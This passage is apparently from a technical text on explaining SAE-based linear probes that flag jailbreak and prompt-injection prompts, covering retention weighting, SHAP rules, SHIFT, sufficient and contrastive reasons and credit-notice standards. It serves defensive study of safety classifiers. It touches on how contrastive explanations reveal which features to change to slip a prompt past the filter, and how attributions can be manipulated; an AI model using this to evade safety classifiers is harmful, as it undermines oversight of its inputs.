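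A developer can test the weighted probe on unfamiliar data, but the dataset used for the test must not influence the retention scores. If she calculates retention from all the datasets and then tests on LLMail, LLMail's labels have already helped to decide which weights to shrink. A nested version of LODO avoids this. With Gandalf merged into Mosscap, there are 17 datasets, and the developer repeats these steps for each one:

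1. Set the dataset aside and train a probe on the other 16.
2. Leave out each of those 16 in turn, retrain on the remaining 15, and calculate every feature's retention from these refits.
3. Multiply the weights from step 1 by these retentions, and refit only the bias on the 16 datasets.
4. Test the weighted probe and the unweighted probe from step 1 on the dataset set aside at the start.

The first step takes 17 probes. The second takes 136, one for each pair of datasets, because the order in which they are left out doesn't matter. Fomin reports that each logistic regression takes minutes. At five minutes each, all 153 probes would take about 13 hours on one machine.

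The developer should also test a version of the probe with the retention scores shuffled among the features. Shrinking weights can sometimes help a classifier on new data regardless of which weights shrink, and the shuffled version would show how much of any improvement came from that. If the properly weighted probe did better than both the shuffled and unweighted versions, retention would have identified features that mattered on unfamiliar data. That would be a good reason to deploy the weighted probe, but not to use its attributions to explain the old probe.

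### True to the model or true to the data

A defender of the filter could reply that an explanation should help people understand malicious prompts, and that the arithmetic of one particular probe matters little. Researchers have had a similar dispute about SHAP. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that explaining the model and explaining the data are both legitimate aims, and that the choice depends on the application.

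They compare SHAP's two rules for handling features that are switched off, calling the usual one interventional and the one that keeps to realistic combinations observational. In one experiment, they trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, so the interventional rule gave it no credit, but the observational rule gave it some because it correlates with measurements the model did use. The observational result is a poor description of the model's calculation, but it could alert a regulator that a model indirectly relies on a characteristic its developer has removed.

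Chen and colleagues prefer the interventional rule for applicants who have been refused a bank loan. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. They then ranked each applicant's features by attribution and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. The test's design largely guaranteed this result, since a feature's interventional attribution in a linear model is exactly the change that results from setting the feature to its average. Still, that change is what the applicant wants to know about.

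Chen and colleagues also searched for genes that affect how a cancer responds to drugs. They took real gene-activity measurements from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a Lasso regression, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional one because it gave some credit to those that Lasso had ignored. They got similar results with the interventional rule by switching to elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights among correlated features. This took seconds, whereas preparing the observational calculation took six hours. A developer who is unhappy with the features a model relies on may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation.

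Later work disputes how often anyone needs the interventional rule. Freiesleben and König object that it tests models on inputs unlike their training data, where two models that fit the same data equally well can disagree. They accept such inputs for debugging and robustness checks, but think most users care about the inputs a model is qualified to handle. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, go further and count an attribution as valid only if the distribution of the data supports it. Their method measures how much more typical the feature's value is among examples the classifier puts in the predicted class than among all other examples. A developer can also replace the classifier's predictions with the true labels, in which case the method explains the data without a classifier.

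Both rules can be manipulated. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an attack on the interventional rule in which a developer takes a model that relies entirely on a sensitive feature, such as racial background, and changes its behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. This can make the feature's attribution disappear even though the model still discriminates in practice. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) concludes that the observational rule is also vulnerable to manipulation and violates some natural axioms.

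A linear probe allows a simple version of the trick. If the features for role-play and dialogue always appear together at the same strength, a developer can change their weights from 3 and 1 to 0 and 4. The probe's decisions on real prompts stay the same, but role-play disappears from the explanation. An observational attribution would still give role-play some credit, so an auditor who suspects manipulation has reason to use both rules.

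Both of the rules that Chen and colleagues compare divide up the score of the classifier that made the decision. LODO-weighted shares do not add up to that score, so the weighting is not true to the model in either sense. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually a badly posed question, because the methods satisfy different axioms, but their argument does not make LODO weighting another legitimate choice.

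It isn't clearly true to the data either. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) propose that explanations meant to reveal something about the data should, at a minimum, give a feature significant credit only if it is statistically associated with the label. They list popular methods that fail this requirement by crediting features that only correct errors in other features. Deletion tests don't detect the failure, because deleting such a feature makes the classifier less accurate.

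Multiplying by retention would not solve this problem. If every dataset contains prompts in several languages, the language feature B keeps its weight whichever dataset the developer leaves out. Its retention is then close to 1, so the filter leaves it in the list even though it has no association with malice. Retention measures how much a weight depends on the benchmark's composition, not whether the feature is associated with the label. A feature's covariance with the classifier's score is a better guide to that association, and Haufe and colleagues cite extensions of this approach to nonlinear models and single predictions.

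Freiesleben and König also argue that no single explanation can serve a regulator, a physician and a developer at once, and the same applies to people reading an explanation of a blocked prompt. The developer needs an attribution that is true to the model, because she has to find out what the classifier uses, even if it is embarrassing. The supplier needs one too, although which features are useful to him depends on what he wants to do. Freiesleben and König give the example of age. Advice on how to get a different decision should leave age out, since people cannot become younger, but age discrimination may be a good reason to contest the decision. Similarly, the supplier cannot easily send an email without a header, so knowing about the header does not help him reword the message, but it does give him an excellent reason to complain, and the weighted list would deprive him of that reason.

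Only the analyst has a strong interest in the data side, because she wants to know whether the email is an attack. Even she should not see the weighted list by itself, since it omits the most useful fact about this alert, which is that the email would have passed without the header.

### Removing the features from the classifier

A developer who is confident that a feature is an artefact can remove it from the classifier and then explain the modified classifier. The explanation no longer lists the artefact because the classifier no longer uses it. Fomin tried this, in effect setting retention to 0 for every flagged feature and 1 for all others.

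On Llama, removing the 14 flagged features left the mean AUC on the mixed datasets almost unchanged. On Gemma, setting 22 flagged features to zero raised accuracy under LODO by 0.7 points. Of seven attempts to close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data, only this one consistently helped, and the improvement was small. Both experiments used features identified from all the datasets, including those on which the classifier was then tested, so neither is as clean as the nested test.

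These results are the closest available evidence about the weighted probe, and they give little reason to expect it to do much better than the original. The remaining features may compensate, as Fomin suggests. If five features respond to the LIGHTHOUSE system prompt and the developer removes two, the probe can still use the other three, which will appear in its explanations instead. A developer who removes an artefact therefore has to run the attributions again and look for substitutes.

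People can also choose which features to remove by judging what each one means. Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced SHIFT, in which a person inspects the SAE features that contribute most to a classifier's accuracy and removes those irrelevant to the task. They tested it on short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could predict profession perfectly from gender. Retention could not have found this artefact, because it requires leaving out a dataset and there was only one.

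The researchers identified 67 features that contributed to the classifier and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The worst group is the one of these four that the classifier labelled least accurately.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
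|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 |

SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without any new labels. Marks and colleagues also used balanced labels to pick the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing those features gave the same overall accuracy as SHIFT but only 62.9 per cent on the worst group, so choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with balanced labels.

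SHIFT needs an unfiltered explanation because a person has to find the gender features among those that influence the classifier, and these would be harder to find if the attribution had already given them less weight. Once the person has identified a suspected artefact, SHIFT removes it from the classifier. LODO weighting removes it only from the explanation and leaves the classifier unchanged.

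Critics have objected that the test was too easy, because pronouns and titles such as "she" and "Mr" give away a person's gender. They repeated the experiment but removed only the ten features found immediately after the model's embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector before any other processing. Accuracy still reached 85.6 per cent overall and 72.3 per cent on the worst group. They then deleted the gendered words from the biographies and trained a new classifier on the edited text, without using an SAE. It was 93.7 per cent accurate overall and 89.2 per cent accurate on the worst group. The critics conclude only that this dataset cannot show that SHIFT needs SAEs, not that SHIFT is a bad method.

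*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, automates SHIFT in the spurious correlation removal test described earlier. The score is the improvement in accuracy divided by the improvement that training on balanced data would bring. SHIFT's result before retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. But *SAEBench* uses a probe to select the features to remove, so it omits the human judgement that made SHIFT interesting.

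Role-play would be a harder test than gender. Gender is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse, and deleting a few words from a text removes most of the evidence of it. But many jailbreaks depend on role-play, and no short list of words identifies it. Removing the role-play feature might let through some attacks along with the teacher's prompt. The developer would need to test the altered classifier on harmful and harmless role-play before deploying it.

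### Showing retention next to the attribution

The developer can show the retention score in a separate column instead of multiplying it into the explanation, and rank features by their actual shares of the logit. For the supplier's email, the first line would show that the header has a share of 3.0 and loses 90 per cent of its weight when the developer leaves out a particular dataset, identified by name. The analyst could then see both what caused the alert and why she might distrust it.

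The explanation could also show the logit without any of the low-retention features. For the email, this is −0.5, so the alert depends on a feature that the classifier learned from one dataset. If the logit were 2.0, the alert would stand without those features, and the analyst would not need to determine whether they were artefacts.

The analyst should not dismiss an alert only because it depends on low-retention features. For example, the hidden command in a tool output has a share of 2.5 and a retention of 0.08, with the same bias of −1.0. The classifier flags it with a logit of 1.5, which falls to −1.0 without the feature. The display would look much like the one for the supplier's harmless email, but this alert is real. "Depends on one dataset" would therefore be a more accurate name for the column than "artefact". The analyst can use the column to decide which alerts to investigate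 by reading the prompt or, if she has no access to it, by asking someone who does.

An experiment would need to test whether two columns help analysts more than one. *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024) recommends judging explanation methods by whether they bring a measurable benefit, and rejects the view that explanations must aim to increase users' trust. The experiment could give analysts a mix of real attacks and false alarms caused by known artefacts. Some analysts would see the weighted list, some the unweighted list, and some the shares and retention side by side. The measure of success would be how many alerts they judged correctly, because a list that only made them more confident would do harm whenever the classifier was wrong.

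## Indicative and exhaustive explanations

Whether or not a developer weights features by retention, an explanation lists only a few of those that affected the score. Fomin acknowledges this when he describes his individual explanations as "indicative rather than exhaustive". An indicative explanation names some features that contributed to a decision, without claiming to name them all. An exhaustive explanation accounts for everything the decision rested on, which could mean any of three things:

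- It could account for the whole score, so that the listed numbers add up to the logit.
- It could list every set of features that would have been enough to block the prompt.
- It could name every concept in the prompt that affected the outcome.

An explanation can be exhaustive in one sense and badly incomplete in another. A developer checking the classifier's arithmetic needs an explanation that accounts for the whole score. The drama teacher needs every set of features sufficient to trigger the block, because removing one reason for it won't help her if another remains. The analyst would like to know all the concepts involved, since she has to judge a prompt she cannot see.

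### Accounting for the whole score

A developer could account for the SAE probe's full score on one page by listing the bias and the shares of the 47 or so active features. Fomin lists only the ten largest shares for his flagged role-play prompt.

| Label of the feature | Share of the logit |
|---|---|
| Toxic roleplay | 15.89 |
| Harmful AI responses | 13.44 |
| Non-English/encoding | 10.79 |
| Dual-mode jailbreaks | 4.05 |
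| Chemical/explosive | 3.16 |
| Robot/persona roleplay | 3.01 |
| "Ignore safety" | 2.50 |
| Inappropriate content with minors | 2.29 |
| Garbled characters | 2.27 |
| Multilingual | 2.27 |
| Sum of the ten | 59.67 |
| Bias and all unlisted features | −57.52 |
| Logit | 2.15 |

The last three rows are not in Fomin's paper but follow from his figures. The ten shares sum to 59.67, so the bias and the unlisted features must contribute about −57.5 to bring the logit down to 2.15. That logit corresponds to his reported probability of 0.896. The calculation assumes that this probability came from the SAE probe, as the formula he gives with the example implies.

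The ten features look like overwhelming evidence against the prompt, but it would pass at the more conservative threshold of 0.9. A second prompt with the same ten shares would get the opposite verdict if its unlisted features contributed 3 less, because its logit would then be −0.85.

Fomin does not report the bias, so the example doesn't show how the −57.5 divides between the bias and the unlisted features. He calls the list the top ten by "contribution magnitude". If he ranked them by absolute size, no unlisted feature can have a share below −2.27. Without the bias, it would then take at least 26 unlisted features close to that limit to reach −57.5. The prompt probably has about 37 unlisted active features, so this is possible but unlikely, and the bias probably accounts for much of the total. If he ranked only by positive size, a single unlisted feature could have a share of −30, and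 an analyst would want to know what it responds to.

A large negative bias could also help explain why the "Non-English/encoding" feature ranks third on a prompt in plain English. Like the end-of-message feature in the first example, it may respond to the marker at which Fomin reads every prompt. It would then be active on every prompt, and the bias would cancel its usual contribution. Another possible explanation is that the label is wrong.

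Even a complete list of shares would account only for the SAE probe, not for the main probe that makes the decision.

### Necessary and redundant features

A developer could shorten the explanation by keeping only the features without which the prompt would have passed. In Fomin's example, this test keeps all ten. Even the smallest share, 2.27, is larger than the logit of 2.15, so setting any one of the features to zero would let the prompt through. By this test, "Garbled characters" was as necessary as "Toxic roleplay". This happens because the prompt was so close to the threshold. If the logit had been 15, only "Toxic roleplay" would have been necessary.

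On a prompt far above the threshold, the same test may find no necessary features. Suppose a simplified classifier has features that are either on or off. Role-play and dangerous chemicals each have a weight of 3, and the bias is −2. Both features are on for the teacher's prompt, so the logit is 4. Removing either one would lower the logit to 1, and the classifier would still block the prompt, so neither feature looks necessary. If both were removed, the logit would be −2 and the prompt would pass.

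The two features are redundant because either can support the verdict alone. Shanklin and colleagues describe the same problem in lending. If a lender applies a penalty when either of two factors is adverse, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so testing each factor separately shows no effect from either.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Researchers in formal explainability, which seeks explanations with mathematical guarantees, handle redundancy by describing sets of features. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines two kinds. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the decision.

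Adding irrelevant features to a sufficient reason leaves it sufficient, so researchers look for minimal ones. A reason is subset-minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. It is cardinally minimal if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. A prompt can have many subset-minimal reasons of different sizes.

For a linear classifier with on/off features, there is a simple formula. Let δⱼ be the most that the logit could fall if feature j changed. This is wⱼ for a feature that is on and has a positive weight, and the size of wⱼ for a feature that is off and has a negative weight. For all other features it is zero, because changing them cannot lower the logit. If s is the logit of the prompt, a set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when

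sum of δⱼ over all features outside the set < s.

This rearranges a condition from Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*. They prove that adding features to the set in descending order of δⱼ until the condition holds gives a smallest sufficient reason.

To see how this works, add a feature for school assignments to the teacher's classifier, with a weight of −2. The teacher did not mention her class, so this feature is off and the logit is still 4. The values of δ are 3 for role-play, 3 for chemicals and 2 for school assignments. Role-play alone is not a sufficient reason, because the other two values add up to 5, which is more than 4. Any two of the three features are sufficient, so the prompt has three minimal sufficient reasons:

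- role-play and chemicals
- role-play and the absence of a school assignment
- chemicals and the absence of a school assignment.

Two of these reasons include something missing from the prompt, which a list of active features would not show. The contrastive reasons are even more useful to the teacher. She could get the prompt past the classifier by removing both the role-play and the chemicals, but then she would have no exercise. She could instead remove the role-play and mention the class, which would give a logit of 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, or keep the role-play, mention the class and remove the chemicals. The formula describes changes to features, so she would still have to find words that produce them.

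### What the other features may do

These results assume that the remaining features can take any value. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) distinguishes this robust definition from a baseline definition, which sets the remaining features to fixed reference values. If the reference is zero, role-play alone is enough to block the teacher's prompt, because 3 − 2 = 1, and chemicals alone is also enough.

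The two definitions can give very different explanations of Fomin's prompt. Marques-Silva and colleagues extend their formula to numerical features with known limits, and the activations in this SAE cannot fall below zero. Under the robust definition, every sufficient reason must include all ten listed features, because setting any of them to zero would reverse the verdict. It might also have to include thousands of inactive features with negative weights, because the definition allows them all to become active at once.

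Under the baseline definition, which features are sufficient depends on the bias, which Fomin does not report. If the bias were −10, "Toxic roleplay" and each of the next two features, including "Non-English/encoding", would be sufficient alone. If it were −57, at least nine of the ten features would be needed. Both values are compatible with everything Fomin reports about the example, so a reader cannot tell whether any one of three features was enough to block the prompt or almost all ten were needed.

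A third option is to require that the decision stays the same with high probability instead of always. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, show how much this can shorten an explanation. Their example has 1,000 features, all on. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the total must reach 1,250. Every strict sufficient reason needs 251 features. But if the other features switch on or off at random, the first feature is enough by itself with a probability of at least 0.999999.

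Their method for finding such explanations quickly gives every other feature an even chance of being on. This is unrealistic for an SAE, because about 65,000 of the 131,072 features would be active at once, compared with the usual 47. A developer could draw the other features' values from real prompts instead. The explanation would then mean something like "99 per cent of real prompts with these features get blocked". An analyst could understand that, although the percentage would depend on which prompts the developer used.

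### Listing every sufficient set

An explanation that listed every minimal sufficient reason would usually be far too long to read. Suppose 20 features each contribute 1 to the logit and the bias is −10. Under the baseline definition with a reference of zero, any 11 of the features are enough to block the prompt, so there are 167,960 minimal sufficient reasons, none better than the others.

Marques-Silva and colleagues found similar numbers in practice. They trained simple linear classifiers on 37 public datasets and listed the minimal sufficient reasons for 94,174 individual predictions, stopping at a million for each. They found about 29,200 reasons per prediction on average, and some predictions reached the limit. Listing the reasons was fast, never taking more than 12 seconds for a million.

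A summary may be more useful than the full list of reasons. The researchers counted how often each feature appeared among the reasons for a prediction and compared the most common features with SHAP's top five. The two sets usually overlapped but sometimes shared no features. A developer could report such counts for a blocked prompt to show which features were necessary, because they appear in every reason, and which had substitutes, because they appear in, say, half of them.

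*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) keeps the list short by requiring that the sets do not overlap. Its method replaces features with average values one at a time, always choosing the feature whose replacement lowers the score least. It then restores them in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold, and the restored features form one sufficient set. The method removes that set and repeats the process until the remaining features are no longer enough for the decision. In one beer review, it found three separate groups of words, each enough for the classifier to predict a favourable opinion of the aroma.

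This would work well for the teacher's two redundant features, because role-play and chemicals would each appear as a separate reason. But it does not find every sufficient set. If three features each add 2 to a logit with a bias of −3, any two are enough. The method would report one pair and miss the other two, because it stops when the remaining feature isn't enough alone.

The method also returns nothing if the average input already meets the threshold. This would happen with the classifier in this subject's first example, which gave an average prompt a logit of 0.4. Carter and colleagues argue that such a decision is a kind of default, so it is hard to say which part of the input caused it.

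Word-level explanations are much harder to compute, because words affect the score through the language model. Bassan and colleagues cite earlier proofs that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for a decision tree and harder still for a neural network. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case. The approximate method of Carter and colleagues would need about 125,000 runs of Llama to find the first set of words in a 500-word prompt. A company could run it for an occasional appeal but not for every alert.

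### Concepts that are missing from the list

Even a list of every sufficient set of features might omit concepts that mattered, because a concept can be hidden in the SAE error or spread over many features. For example, 20 features that each add 0.5 because of the prompt's classroom setting would add 10 in total, but none would rank near the top ten in Fomin's example.

Conversely, several entries can stand for a single concept. Three of Fomin's ten labels describe role-play or an alternative persona, and their shares add up to 22.95. Three others concern languages, encodings or garbled text, and their shares add up to 15.33. If a developer grouped each set, the language features would rank above "Harmful AI responses", which is second in the original list. The ranking therefore depends on how finely the SAE divides each concept.

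No calculation on the probe can guarantee that a list includes every relevant concept. A developer can test for omissions by rewriting the prompt without a particular concept, such as the classroom setting, and measuring the change in the main probe's logit. This can reveal only the omissions that someone thinks to test.

### The case for short lists

Most people do not want an exhaustive explanation. *Explainable AI* (2017), which draws on social science research, points out that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. The explainer selects one or two causes, and the listener fills in the rest. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite work from 1956 to suggest that more than nine features is probably too many for a person to use. Fomin's list of ten is slightly over this limit.

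A short list of features need not mislead readers if there is a sensible rule for what it includes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a longer review of the same research, discusses how abnormality, timing, control and social norms affect which causes people consider. Abnormality is a good reason to leave out a feature that is active on every prompt, and measuring shares against an average automatically excludes such features. Control is a good reason to tell the teacher about role-play first, and only then about the marker at the end of her message, because she cannot change the marker.

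Choosing features because their labels fit the verdict is a worse rule. A Zenity Labs post explains a role-play prompt about building a bomb with four features, which it presents as a few examples out of many. All four appear in Fomin's list of ten, but the post omits the features ranked first and third there. If the two examples use the same prompt, the four features' combined share is 23.66, about 40 per cent of the total for the ten. The post acknowledges that some active features are hard to interpret or unrelated to the topic. Leaving such features out makes the explanation easier to read, but removes the evidence that the classifier may be using something odd.

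An exhaustive explanation also creates a security risk, because an attacker could learn from a full set of contrastive reasons which features to change to get a prompt through. A company might therefore give its own developers the complete explanation and blocked users a shorter one. The shorter one would still need a rule that prevents the company from leaving out embarrassing reasons.

### The rule for credit denials

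American law requires a lender that refuses someone credit to send a notice giving the "principal reasons". According to the official guidance that Shanklin and colleagues quote, these reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, and the notice may not omit any principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The law therefore requires a selective explanation, but does not let the lender choose whichever reasons look best.

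The rule discourages discrimination, because lenders know they will have to give reasons. It also helps applicants improve their applications and correct mistakes in their records. In 2022, the regulator stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applies equally to decisions by complex algorithms. It withdrew that statement in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the underlying requirement remains in force.

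The law does not cover blocked prompts, but a company could adopt the same standard. Its notice of principal reasons for blocking Fomin's prompt could not omit the language features just because they look strange. The company would first have to establish whether they were reasons at all. One method in the official guidance compares an applicant's scores with the average among people who only just qualified for credit. The equivalent for a classifier would compare the prompt's feature activations with the average among harmless prompts that only just passed. If the third feature is equally active on those prompts, its share is zero and the notice can leave it out, but if it is unusually active on Fomin's prompt, the notice should include it.

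Even with a good reference, it can be hard to decide which reasons are principal. Shanklin and colleagues examine a proposal by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo to group related features into factors and rank the factors with a form of SHAP. In one invented case, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the score for default risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the joint effect into 2 for each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and recent enquiries.

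Correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice would. If the figure for existing credit was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. This problem does not arise among the features of a linear probe, but it could in a nonlinear classifier, or when a developer traces a probe's score back to words.

### What to report with a list

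A list of the largest positive shares, measured against zero, shows only that each listed feature was active and raised the SAE probe's logit by the stated amount, and that no unlisted feature raised it by more than the last one listed. It does not show that the listed features would have been enough to block the prompt, that removing one of them would let the prompt through, or that a subject missing from the list played no part.

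She would learn much more from a few additional numbers. The table below gives an invented explanation of the main probe's score for a version of the teacher's prompt that mentions her class. It uses an SAE from the same layer as the probe.

| Part of the score | Share of the logit |
|---|---|
| Role-play | 5.0 |
| Dangerous chemicals | 4.0 |
| 14 other features that raised the score | 3.0 |
| School assignments | −2.5 |
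| 19 other features that lowered the score | −1.5 |
| Bias | −6.0 |
| SAE error | 0.5 |
| Logit (threshold 0) | 2.5 |

The explanation names two features that raised the score, and they account for 9.0 of the 12.0 points (75 per cent) from all such features. This is a better measure of coverage than dividing by the logit, which can give absurd results. In Fomin's example, the ten listed shares add up to almost 28 times the logit. Their coverage by the first measure is unknown because he does not report the remaining positive shares. If the prompt had 47 active features, and none of the 37 unlisted ones had a share above 2.27, coverage could be from 42 to 100 per cent.

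Coverage also depends on the baseline. In the earlier example with role-play, household advice and the end of a chat message, the end-of-message feature provides 9.0 of the 11.0 positive points against a baseline of zero, so a list with only that feature would have 82 per cent coverage. Against the average prompt, the same feature provides 0.3 of 2.1 points, or 14 per cent. Unless the explanation states its baseline, a vendor could therefore advertise high coverage by listing features that are active on every prompt.

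The negative shares matter most to the analyst. In the table, the school feature lowers the score by 2.5, which suggests that the alert may be false and that somebody should read the prompt. A list of reasons for the block would omit this evidence in the teacher's favour. The same evidence would also help the developer, who could see that the classifier detected the classroom setting but gave it too little weight.

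The bias of −6.0 means that the features must add up to more than 6.0 before the classifier blocks a prompt. Here, role-play and chemicals add up to 9.0, so together they would be enough without any other features, but neither would be enough alone. Removing either one would let the prompt pass, because each contributes more than the logit of 2.5.

The SAE error of 0.5 is too small to have changed the outcome. If it were larger than the logit, as in the earlier two-number example, we would have to add to the explanation that the features alone were not enough to block the prompt.
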